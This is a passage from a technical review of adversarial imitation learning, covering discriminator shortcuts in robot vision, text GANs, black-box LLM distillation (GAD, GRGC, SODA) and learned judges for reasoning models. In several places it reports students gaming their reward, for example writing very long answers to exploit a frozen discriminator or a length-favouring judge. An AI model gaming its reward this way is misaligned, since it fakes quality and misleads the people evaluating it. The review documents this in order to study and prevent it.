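*Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2017) used domain confusion. A second classifier learns to predict from the features which setting an image came from, and training passes its gradient back to the feature network with the sign reversed, so the features change in the direction that makes the classifier worse. On two simple simulated tasks, policies trained this way were competitive with, though not as good as, GAIL policies whose demonstrations came from the learner's own viewpoint. Policies trained from one viewpoint failed badly when run in the other setting.

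DisentanGAIL constrains mutual information to limit how much the features reveal about the setting. Both DisentanGAIL and domain confusion need some footage of poor or random behaviour in the expert's setting. Without it, every recording from that setting shows expert behaviour, so hiding the setting from the discriminator also hides whether the behaviour is expert. Domain confusion also adds another adversary to training that is already hard to balance. In Żołna and colleagues' tests, it did not adequately prevent shortcuts even though the expert and the agent were seen from the same viewpoint.

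The discriminator can also compare latent states, which are compact descriptions that a network computes from several frames. V-MAIL takes them from a learned world model. LAIfO, the method in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023), estimates them from a short sequence of images without a world model. A sequence shows how fast things move, which a single frame cannot, but using one does not remove the background. A world model trained to reconstruct its images has to keep the background in its latent state.

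C-LAIfO adds contrastive learning to remove this shortcut. It makes two randomly altered versions of each clip and trains the encoder to give them similar features, while pushing the features of different clips apart. The critic's loss also trains the encoder, so the features keep information that helps predict future reward. Without the critic's loss, the method failed even on the easiest visual mismatch.

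Giammarino and colleagues compared C-LAIfO with three other methods, using 100 expert videos and six seeds. PatchAIL, which scores small regions of the image, and LAIfO used the same augmentation as C-LAIfO.

| Method | Different lighting | Full mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO | 895 | 509 |
| LAIfO | 65 | 206 |
| PatchAIL | 18 | 122 |
| DisentanGAIL | 28 | 31 |

The gap between C-LAIfO and LAIfO is the most informative because C-LAIfO builds directly on LAIfO. Augmentation alone left most of the lighting problem unsolved, and the contrastive loss fixed it. DisentanGAIL's scores are weaker evidence against mutual-information constraints in general, because DisentanGAIL uses its invariant features only for the reward, while C-LAIfO also uses its own for the policy and critic. The comparison also comes from the paper that proposed C-LAIfO.

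Sharing an encoder between the discriminator and the critic adds another source of instability. The critic's loss shapes the features, the features determine the reward, and the reward changes the critic's targets, all while the encoder, discriminator and critic start out untrained.

### Scoring patches instead of whole images

PatchAIL's discriminator gives each small region of the image its own probability, and the program averages the resulting rewards. In the original design, an 84×84 image yields 39×39 overlapping patches, each 22 pixels wide. A single background pixel falls inside at most 121 of the 1,521 patches, about 8%, so the discriminator can still use the other 92% to distinguish good behaviour from bad.

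On seven control tasks where the expert and the learner had the same scene, the patch discriminator led to an average return 44% higher after 500,000 frames than a discriminator that shared the critic's encoder. By a million frames, the lead shrank to 11%. Scoring individual pixels failed to produce a good policy, and very large patches made training unstable.

Averaging gives no protection against different lighting, because lighting changes every patch, and PatchAIL scored only 18 in the lighting test above. Small patches can also miss relationships between distant objects, such as whether a block is above the right box.

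### Pretrained encoders

A large vision network pretrained on other images can supply features, so the discriminator doesn't have to learn them from a few demonstrations. If the network stays frozen, training updates only a small classifier on top, which leaves less capacity for memorizing the background.

Some of this benefit does not depend on pretraining. Żołna and colleagues tested a small discriminator on top of a frozen convolutional network with random weights. With early stopping, this setup beat behavioural cloning on the lifting task with two extra blocks, which ordinary GAIL could not do, but it did clearly worse than TRAIL. A fair test of a pretrained encoder should therefore compare it with a random one of the same size.

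The best recent comparison of pretrained backbones comes from image generation. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator FLUX with three discriminators. One used DINOv3, a vision-only network, another a copy of FLUX, and the third Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text. The table gives scores for following the prompt (UniGen-Bench) and for predicted human preference (HPSv3) after 400 training steps.

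| Discriminator | Prompt score, gradient | Preference, gradient | Prompt score, plain reward | Preference, plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 60.65 | 10.28 | 64.23 | 11.30 |
| FLUX | 62.70 | 12.35 | 63.33 | 11.40 |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.17 | 10.82 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

"Gradient" means the generator follows the discriminator's gradient directly, and "plain reward" means it receives only a score. Before fine-tuning, FLUX scored 51.84 and 8.71. DINOv3 was the weakest choice with gradients. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because it doesn't receive the prompt, and so cannot assess whether the picture matches, and because its gradients are easier to exploit.

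The plain-reward results favour the second reason. A discriminator that does not receive the prompt should do worse in both versions, but with a plain reward DINOv3 nearly matched Qwen3-VL and beat FLUX on following the prompt. Robot policies usually get a plain reward too, so this is mildly encouraging for vision-only encoders. But an image generator controls the whole image, so these experiments do not test whether pretrained features ignore a background the policy cannot change.

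A frozen encoder also misses some details, and training the discriminator cannot recover them. If the encoder's features are nearly the same when a gripper touches a block and when it stops 5 millimetres short, the reward will be nearly the same too. Fine-tuning the encoder can recover such details, but it also lets the discriminator find shortcuts again.

### Distances in a feature space

With images, optimal-transport methods such as PWIL use a feature space to measure the distance between the learner's frames and the expert's. ROT combines a similar reward with behavioural cloning. With one demonstration, PatchAIL with cloning learned faster than ROT, but ROT's final performance was slightly better.

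A fixed distance has an advantage over a classifier because training cannot enlarge an irrelevant difference. Suppose every learner frame differs from every expert frame by 10 in a background feature and by t in a task feature. The squared distance is t² + 100, and the constant 100 doesn't change the best pairing or the ranking of behaviours. With the unsquared distance, √(t² + 100), the ranking also stays the same, but the signal becomes very weak, since reducing t from 1 to 0 lowers the distance only from 10.05 to 10.

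This argument holds only if the difference is constant. If irrelevant blocks are in different places in every demonstration, the nearest expert frame may be the one with the most similar block positions rather than the most similar behaviour. The features then have to exclude the blocks, so the method depends on its encoder as much as a discriminator with a frozen encoder does.

### Keeping images out of the discriminator

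The discriminator can take different inputs from the policy. In *TAD*, a 7-billion-parameter policy received images and an instruction, while the discriminator received only eight joint positions. The simulated task was to put an object on a plate, and the starting policy succeeded in 26.2% of episodes.

An earlier version gave the discriminator a longer list of state and action features. The discriminator's accuracy approached 99.8% within a few steps, and the policy did not improve. Weakening the discriminator until its accuracy was 70–80% did not help either. The version with joint positions eventually reached 76.6% success, but the new inputs cannot explain all of the improvement. With these inputs and a low learning rate for the policy, success stayed at 26.2%. It rose to 68.8% in a run with a learning rate 25 times higher, then to 76.6% with more policy updates per batch. Nobody tested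 the original inputs at the higher learning rate.

Joint positions leave out the object as well as the background, so the discriminator cannot tell a robot that places the object from one that makes the same movement with an empty gripper. In one episode, the robot put the object on the plate and then took it off again. Only 58.6% of episodes ended in success, though a comparison method without a discriminator had a similar drop, from 81.6% to 59.4%.

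### Testing for shortcuts

The most useful test for shortcuts uses only the first frames of each episode. Before the task begins, the discriminator has no legitimate way to tell the expert from the learner, so its accuracy on held-out episodes should be near 50%. With the first frame from 50 expert and 50 learner episodes, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so 65% accuracy is a clear warning. Researchers can check for a shortcut before any policy training by training a new classifier on early frames alone. TRAIL can then use the same kind of frames in its constraint.

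Scoring held-out demonstrations reveals whether the discriminator has memorized its training scenes. In the task with extra blocks, GAIL's discriminator gave its training demonstrations scores close to 1 but scored 25 new demonstrations below 0.5, as if they came from the learner. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets alike. This test misses any feature that distinguishes all the expert's footage from the learner's, such as the colour of the gripper, because the new demonstrations have it too.

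Swapping backgrounds detects those shared differences. In a simulator, the program can replay the expert's movements in the learner's scene, label them as expert behaviour, and do the same with random movements in the expert's scene. The average logits below are made-up examples of a bad result.

| | Expert's scene | Learner's scene |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's movements | +4 | −3 |
| Random movements | +3 | −4 |

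Changing the scene moves the logit by 7, while changing the behaviour moves it by only 1. A good discriminator would respond more to behaviour than to scene. Giammarino and colleagues checked their encoder with the same four kinds of footage. They plotted the features in two dimensions and found that only C-LAIfO grouped them by behaviour rather than by scene. With real cameras, pasting one background behind the other robot is a rougher substitute, because the edges of the cut-out can become a new shortcut.

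Sohm and colleagues' probe on Klask does the same for a discriminator that reads state variables. They suggest that a discriminator too weak to train a policy can still help a designer choose which features to include in a hand-written reward.

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, are less reliable. In PatchAIL's experiments on seven tasks, most of the maps produced by Grad-CAM, a common technique, were hard to interpret. A map that highlights the background is reason to suspect a shortcut, but highlighting the object doesn't rule one out. The red block may be highlighted whether the discriminator has memorized where it started or is checking that the robot has lifted it.

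## Discriminator rewards for text generation and model distillation

A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt plus the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A complete response is one episode. Supervised training on human text is behavioural cloning, so the model gets no training in continuing from its own mistakes. Text-generation researchers call this problem exposure bias, and it was the main argument for adding a discriminator.

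### The first text GANs

A GAN's image generator learns by adjusting its pixels slightly in the direction of the discriminator's gradient. Words are discrete, so a generator can't adjust "cat" slightly in the same way. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore treats the generator as a policy and uses the discriminator's output as its reward, much as GAIL does.

SeqGAN's discriminator scores only complete sequences, so the generator gets a reward only at the last token. To evaluate an earlier token, SeqGAN completes the sentence several times from that point and averages the scores. With 16 completions for every token except the last, a 20-token sentence needs 304 completions, and the resulting gradient is still noisy.

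Yu and colleagues tested the method on an artificial language, using a recurrent network with random weights (the oracle) to generate 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens. They then scored each trained generator by how improbable its sequences were under the oracle, so lower scores are better. SeqGAN, which began with ordinary likelihood training, scored 8.74, compared with 9.04 for likelihood training alone. The balance between the networks mattered here too. With many generator updates per discriminator update, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its rewards became misleading.

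This test ignores diversity, so a generator that repeats one probable sequence gets an excellent score. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this by lowering the sampling temperature T. Sampling at temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. On the oracle test, the paper's likelihood-trained model improved from 9.40 at T = 1 to 5.50 at T = 0.4, a far better score than SeqGAN's. At T = 0.001 it scored 4.58 while producing the same sequence every time.

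A fairer comparison varies the temperature of every model and plots quality against diversity. Caccia and colleagues built a GAN with improvements from several papers and gave it 300 tuning trials, six times as many as the likelihood model received. Likelihood training still gave better quality at every level of diversity, on the artificial language and on news text. The best GANs used the smallest learning rate and a lot of pretraining, so they had probably moved little from the likelihood solution. Diversity fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and most of the official GAN implementations were prone to extreme mode collapse.

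Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training. ScratchGAN, the model in *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), later narrowed the gap with likelihood training. Its text was slightly more consistent globally than text from likelihood-trained models, but less consistent locally.

### What pretrained models changed

Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, started both networks from pretrained language models, GPT-2 for the policy and RoBERTa for the discriminator. They also made three changes to the training method:

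- The discriminator compares a generated text with a human text for the same prompt and estimates which one is real. The policy's reward is the probability assigned to its own text.
- PPO replaces the simpler learning algorithm that SeqGAN used.
- Human texts with a fixed reward make up 30% of the policy's training data at first, and this share then declines.

The table shows the results of removing each part. The task is to write a sentence containing three given words. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts human text, so lower is better. BLEU-2 measures how many of the output's word pairs also occur in reference sentences.

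| Version | Perplexity | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.85 | 16.23 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 16.94 | 15.14 |
| Discriminator that reads one text at a time | 17.26 | 13.72 |
| No PPO | 111.08 | – |
| No human texts in the policy's data | 132.63 | – |
| SeqGAN with pretrained models | 140.42 | – |

PPO and the human texts prevented training from failing. SeqGAN with pretrained models still diverged, so pretraining did not make training stable, but it did make the reward more meaningful. In a test by Wu and colleagues, the trained discriminator picked the sensible ending of a short story 79.1% of the time, compared with 51.2% for a discriminator without pretraining. The second figure is close to guessing, so that discriminator must have used something other than sense to separate human from generated text. The policy trained with that discriminator also had a lower BLEU-2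 score than likelihood training alone, which reached 15.74.

Human judges preferred the full method to likelihood training on both tasks with prompts, by 60% to 35% and 61% to 23%. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference on two tasks without prompts, where a pairwise discriminator has less information to use because it compares two unrelated sentences.

### Generative adversarial distillation

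Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. If the teacher's owner sells access only to the text it generates, the student can't learn from the teacher's token probabilities, so the usual method is supervised training on the teacher's responses. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which adds a discriminator to this setting.

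The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs one score s per response. For a teacher response and a student response to the same prompt, its loss is

−ln σ(s_teacher − s_student),

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.13 if the teacher's response scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training proceeds as follows.

1. Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots.
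2. Both networks warm up for one epoch (one pass through the data). The student trains on the teacher's responses, and the discriminator trains on pairs with the loss above.
3. In the two adversarial epochs, the student writes eight responses to each prompt and the discriminator scores them.
4. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) turns each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.
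5. The discriminator trains on eight new pairs, each combining the teacher's response with one of the student's.

For a group of four with scores 3, 1, 1 and −1, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 10 to every score would not change the advantages. This suits the pairwise loss, which also depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. GRPO also has no critic, so changing the discriminator can't leave it with outdated value estimates, as it does in off-policy robot learning.

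To evaluate the students, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then rated that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's rating divided by the sum of the two ratings, times 100, so 50 means equal ratings. On this scale, the teacher scored 51.7 on held-out LMSYS prompts.

| Student | Before distillation | Supervised | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
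| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The differences are modest. If the reference answer gets 8 points out of 10, a score of 50.6 corresponds to a rating of about 8.2 and 52.1 to about 8.7. GAD also helped on three other sets of prompts, where supervised distillation either brought small gains or lowered scores. In most human comparisons, people preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time.

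Better imitation can't explain the 14-billion-parameter student's lead over its teacher, since a perfect imitator would only match the teacher's score of 51.7. Length may be part of the explanation. This student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the supervised student, and GPT-4o's instructions list level of detail as a criterion. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which checkpoint to report from those with answers of acceptable length.

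Their ablations identify which parts of the recipe matter. The last column averages the three other sets of prompts.

| Student | Version | LMSYS | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion | No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7 billion | No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7 billion | Supervised only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 3 billion | Full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
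| 3 billion | Cross-entropy instead of pairwise loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3 billion | Discriminator with 7 billion parameters | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 3 billion | Supervised only | 47.5 | 46.2 |

Without discriminator warm-up, the adversarial phase made the student worse. The pairwise loss accounted for most of GAD's advantage over supervised training for the smaller student. One plausible reason is that cross-entropy also trains the discriminator to score different prompts on a common scale, which GRPO does not use. A larger discriminator did not help, which fits the earlier evidence that an overly strong discriminator gives a poor reward.

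Chi and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They trained one for two epochs on the responses of a warmed-up student, then froze it and used it as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was raising its score by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens instead of imitating the teacher. The frozen discriminator had probably seen few such answers labelled as the student's, so it had not learned to give them low scores. When the discriminator kept training, the student remained stable for thousands of steps, although its answers still grew by about a third on LMSYS in the 14-billion-parameter case.

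### Persistent negatives

As in robot control, a discriminator trained only on the latest responses can lose the ability to detect earlier mistakes, so a student model that has stopped making up facts may start again.

In their work on persistent negatives, Ma and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 past comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's response and an earlier student's response. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool instead of new comparisons, so the amount of discriminator training stays the same. GRPO still uses only fresh responses. The pool covers about 16 training steps, far fewer than the replay buffers that worked best for simulated robots.

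The ideal score under the pairwise loss is the log density ratio between the teacher and the negatives, plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose that only two responses are possible. The teacher gives A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, while the current student does the reverse. With fresh negatives, the gap between the two scores is

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

If earlier students produced A and B equally often, an equal mixture of their outputs and the current student's contains A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65. The reward gap between A and B falls to ln(0.8/0.35) − ln(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01. A still earns the higher reward, but the reward is less sensitive to the student's latest change.

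In this example the smaller gap would not affect the student, because GRPO cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation. With three or more kinds of response, the pool can change the gaps by different proportions, which also changes the advantages. Ma and colleagues also prove that the pool reduces the error in the learned reward, but their proof assumes that the pool lowers the variance by more than the bias it adds.

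The new method scored higher than GAD in all 24 combinations of two students (a Qwen and a Llama model), four sets of prompts and three judge models. The experiments used three random seeds, and the average gain was between 1.0 and 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. The 24 results are not independent confirmations, because they share prompts and answers.

The discriminator's accuracy was also steadier with the pool. Over 748 updates, it fell below 50% on fresh comparisons once with the pool and six times with GAD. These counts come from a single run, and each discriminator faced a different student. Average accuracy was about 90% with both methods, so the discriminators could usually tell the students from the teacher.

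### From scores to advantages

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu et al., 2026) traces part of GAD's weakness to how the discriminator's scores are used to train the student. The discriminator's pairwise loss compares student responses with the teacher's, but GRPO compares student responses with each other, and the loss doesn't directly reward the discriminator for separating student responses from one another.

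If the teacher's response scores 2 and two student responses both score 0, the average loss is 0.127. If the student responses score 1 and −1 instead, their mean is unchanged but the loss rises to 0.181. Cui and colleagues prove that, for any fixed mean, the loss is lowest when all student scores are equal. Training doesn't necessarily make them equal, however, because the ideal scores in Ma and colleagues' theorem still differ wherever the density ratio does.

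Nearly equal scores are harmful because GRPO enlarges the differences between them. A group with scores 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98 gets the same advantages as the earlier group with 3, 1, 1 and −1. If the discriminator's typical error is 0.05, the student is learning from noise. In a GAD run of 1,500 steps, about 8.5% of groups had a score spread below 15% of the overall spread, and this share hardly changed during training.

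Their method, GRGC (groupwise reward geometry conditioning), makes two corrections:

- While the discriminator trains, an extra penalty pulls the eight sorted scores toward the spacing of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on the group's mean. The targets are 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above and below the mean.
- Before GRPO computes the advantages, the program standardizes the scores and raises their size to the power 1.5, keeping the sign. A score of 2 was four times as large as a score of 0.5 and becomes eight times as large.

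With GRGC, fewer than 2% of groups had a very small spread, and in all of those the eight responses were identical. The normal spacing is somewhat arbitrary, since eight responses can be about equally good. The penalty then pushes the discriminator to score them differently, though its small weight of 0.01 limits this risk.

With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, GRGC beat GAD for every student and set of prompts in the main comparisons. On LMSYS, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 50.2 with GRGC and 48.4 with GAD after one adversarial epoch. The penalty alone gave 47.5 and the power transformation alone 48.9, so most of the gain came from combining them. After a second epoch, the penalty alone reached 49.6. Together, the penalty and power transformation added about 0.04 seconds to a 62-second training step.

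GRGC's students also wrote shorter answers than GAD's. The 1.5-billion-parameter GRGC student averaged 336 tokens, close to the teacher's 329, while GAD's averaged 396. Cui and colleagues report a larger difference for the 3-billion-parameter student, but the lengths they give for GAD and the supervised student are identical to those in Chi and colleagues' paper, so the comparison may combine separate experiments.

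### SODA: distillation without the game

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, remove the discriminator altogether. Before training, the original student writes one response to each prompt. After supervised warm-up, the student trains for one epoch to prefer the teacher's response to its own old one, using direct preference optimization (DPO). With y⁺ as the teacher's response and y⁻ as the old one, the loss is

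−ln σ(β·[ln(π(y⁺)/π_w(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π_w(y⁻))]),

where π is the student in training, π_w is the student after warm-up, and β is 0.1. If the log-probability of the teacher's response has risen by 10 since warm-up and that of the old response has fallen by 10, the bracket is 20 and the loss is 0.13. This is GAD's pairwise loss with a score computed from the student's own probabilities. ASAF folds the policy into the discriminator in a similar way, but SODA's negatives never change, so neither does its target.

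The fixed target has a drawback. Chen and colleagues present SODA as a way to align the student's distribution with the teacher's, but perfect training would overshoot. The ideal student under this loss is proportional to

π_w · (p/q₀)^(1/β),

where p is the teacher's probability of a response and q₀ is the original student's. Suppose again that the teacher gives A 80% of the time and the original student gives B 80% of the time, and that warm-up makes the two equally likely. Matching the teacher would make A four times as likely as B. With β = 0.1, the ideal DPO solution makes A 16¹⁰ times as likely, about a trillion. One epoch on a finite dataset should stop far short of this, so the amount of training matters more than it would if the teacher's distribution were the end point.

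SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and prompts, by 0.9 points on average. Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from its original paper, which used different training and test settings, so the comparison doesn't show that SODA produces better students. GAD's students had one epoch of warm-up and sampled their test answers at a temperature of 0.8, while SODA's had three epochs and always chose the most probable token.

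The difference in compute is much larger. On eight H100 GPUs, distilling a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours with SODA and 40 with GAD. SODA also used 27% less memory per GPU.

The rejected responses have to come from the student. On LMSYS, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.0 when they came from a Llama model, and to 47.7 when they were deliberately bad responses written by GPT-4o-mini. Replacing the old responses with new ones during training also lowered the score, to 48.5 at step 100 and 47.8 at step 200. Chen and colleagues suggest that by then the student's responses were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. DPO still treats them as the wrong answer, so it may push the student away from good text.

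GAD's discriminator needed fresh responses because the student generates new responses and learns to favor those that score highly, so it can find errors in a frozen discriminator. SODA's student never searches for a high score during training, so it doesn't exploit errors in this way. However, SODA depends on a large gap between teacher and student, and Chen and colleagues expect it to work less well for students with 72 billion parameters or more.

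### Whether the gains justify the cost

Most of these gains are one or two points in scores assigned by another language model, and they vary with the model used as judge. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, GAD's average lead over supervised distillation on the Qwen student was 1.9 points with one judge, 0.5 with another and 0.1 with the third. On the Llama student it ranged from 1.1 to 2.4. Different judges can still rank the same student higher, but a claim that a student has reached its teacher's level depends heavily on which judge is used.

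Cui and colleagues provide the most useful check because they also ran tests that a program can grade. IFEval measures whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a required format, and Math500 measures whether answers to math problems are correct. The results are for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student.

| Method | LMSYS, model judge | IFEval, strict | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
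| Before distillation | 41.9 | – | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 45.4 | 54.6% | 39.8% |
| GAD | 46.1 | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| GRGC | 47.4 | 56.1% | 49.6% |

GAD raised the judge's score by 4 points but lowered accuracy in mathematics. Mathematics was a hard test because only 3.4% of the training prompts concerned it, but the judge's scores alone would not have revealed the loss. GRGC improved on all three measures, which makes its gain over GAD more convincing than a higher judge score alone would.

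Adversarial distillation also takes a lot of compute. Chi and colleagues needed about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs for the 14-billion-parameter student. For a small student and a much stronger teacher, supervised distillation followed by SODA is the sensible starting point, since it gets similar scores in about a tenth of GAD's training time. The adversarial version is more attractive when the student's own answers are already close to the teacher's, although none of these experiments tested students large enough to confirm that. Adversarial training should include a warmup for both networks and use the pairwise loss. GRGC's corrections and the pool of past comparisons add almost no overhead, but nobody has compared them in one program or tested them together.

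Whichever method produces the student, the evaluation should use a judge that was not used to choose the checkpoint, report answer lengths alongside the scores, and include some tasks whose answers a program can check.

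## Training reasoning models against a learned judge

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Many tasks have no verifier, and good answers are often easier to collect than to grade. For these tasks, AIL can use the collected answers as expert data and train a discriminator to provide the reward. Papers on reasoning usually call the discriminator a judge or a critic.

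Distillation rewards a student for resembling a stronger model, but a reasoning model has to give correct answers. The discriminator's labels record only where each answer came from, so it's not obvious that training against it can make a model's answers more accurate.

At least for questions with one right answer, an ideal discriminator would train the policy exactly as a verifier does. Suppose the references always contain the right answer and the policy gives it with probability a. Then the discriminator's output D is 1/(1 + a) for the right answer and 0 for every wrong one. At a = 0.2, for example, the right answer earns 0.83. GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, so these two values produce the same advantages as a verifier's 1 and 0.

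If the reference answers are shorter than the model's, a real discriminator may tell them apart by a shortcut such as length. This is a problem if the discriminator doesn't learn to judge correctness once the policy has learned to match the references' length.

### Comparing answers in pairs

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), which uses one language model as both policy and critic. The model answers a question. It then receives its own answer and the expert's, reasons about them, and either tries to pick out the expert's or declares a tie. The rewards on the mathematical tasks were as follows.

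| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

The critic can declare a tie, and it gains from choosing one answer over the other only if it is more than 55% likely to be right. Without ties, it would have to guess between two equally good answers, which would make the policy's reward random. A tie instead gives the policy a fixed reward of 0.6. Half of the critic's training comparisons come from a replay buffer of all past answers.

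Cai and colleagues tested RARO with Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four integers into an expression that equals 24. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems. The third task was writing poetry, with published poems as the references, and GPT-5 compared each generated poem with the original. The table gives accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath and the win rate against the original poems for poetry.

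| Task and model size | Supervised | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

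On Countdown, the model learned more than style. It learned to try combinations and reject the wrong ones, although the references contained no reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens of reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while the supervised model stayed at 40.7%.

RARO came within about 3 points of training with a verifier on Countdown but stayed 7 to 10 points behind on DeepMath. Checking a Countdown answer takes one calculation, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again. This suggests that training against a learned critic improves correctness only to the extent that the critic can check answers itself.

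Removing parts of the method from the smallest DeepMath run showed how it fails.

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | Stable |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% | – |
| No ties | 38.6% | – |
| Critic scores one answer at a time | 36.9% | The policy's reward varied much more |
| Critic gives no reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie |
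| No replay | 35.4% | Rewards oscillated after about 300 steps, then the critic always declared a tie |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the first two losses could be due to chance. The last two versions did no better than supervised training.

A weak critic ends up always calling a tie because of the reward values. If it can't tell the answers apart, it earns 0.5 on average by guessing and 0.55 by calling a tie. Once every verdict is a tie, every answer earns 0.6 and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. In the full method, the share of ties settled at about 70%, so a share near 100% would be a useful warning sign.

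Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a verifier, and RARO also needed more steps. On poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated, though the quality scores rose overall.

### Scoring the whole reasoning trace

R-AIRL, the method in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the discriminator complete reasoning traces. Longer text contains more stylistic clues to its source, so R-AIRL changes the labels to put both expert and policy writing in each class. The positive examples are expert traces and any policy traces that reach the expert's final answer. The negative examples are policy traces with a different final answer and expert traces with inserted errors, such as a changed number.

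In an ablation on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 56% accuracy with answer matching and 31% without it. Adding both answer matching and inserted errors raised the reward's correlation with correct answers from 0.18 to 0.54 and lowered its correlation with format from 0.28 to 0.11.

On arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, R-AIRL compares the final answer with a reference. This is what a verifier does, although the paper presents R-AIRL as needing no external verifier. The results therefore don't show that labels based on source alone can teach correctness. The method would lose the answer comparison, its most important part, on essays or research plans, where no program can match the final answers.

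The discriminator can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last. The program averages the scores over each response before GRPO, so even token-level scoring gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, and finer scoring may mostly add noise. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.8% on GSM8K when the discriminator scored only the last token, 78.8% when it scored every fifteenth and 38.4% when it scored every token. Supervised training reached 70.1%, and training with a verifier reached 89.0%.

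Across three models and three datasets, the best version of R-AIRL beat supervised training in seven of nine cases, while training with a verifier beat both in all nine. R-AIRL training used a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches and three discriminator updates per policy update. Accuracy was 58% whether or not token rewards were clipped to ±5.

Token-level scores were better suited to locating mistakes. In otherwise correct traces with one inserted arithmetic error, the largest drop in a Llama model's token scores came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the discriminator had trained on the same kinds of inserted errors, so it may do worse on natural mistakes.

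*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) replaces fixed corruptions with a second model that learns to write faulty steps the judge will accept. The method needs full reference solutions and an automatic check that each altered step is wrong.

### Multiplying the judge's score by the verifier's result

A verifier may miss things that people care about, such as whether a bug fix leaves the rest of the program alone. VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way*, therefore uses both signals:

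r = V · D

Here V is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, so wrong answers get no reward, however human they look. Because the discriminator only has to rank the answers that pass, the program trains it only on those.

The score in this product must not be negative. If VARL used the logit, a correct answer with D = 0.1 would receive a reward of −2.2, less than a wrong answer receives. GAIL's reward is positive but has no upper limit, whereas D lies between 0 and 1.

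The paper links this choice to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, because the average of an ideal D falls as that divergence grows. But a policy update holds the reward fixed, so by the rule for matching rewards to divergences, it reduces the KL divergence from the expert's data to an even mixture of expert and policy data. Both divergences are zero only when the policy's data matches the expert's exactly, so the difference affects the path of training more than its goal.

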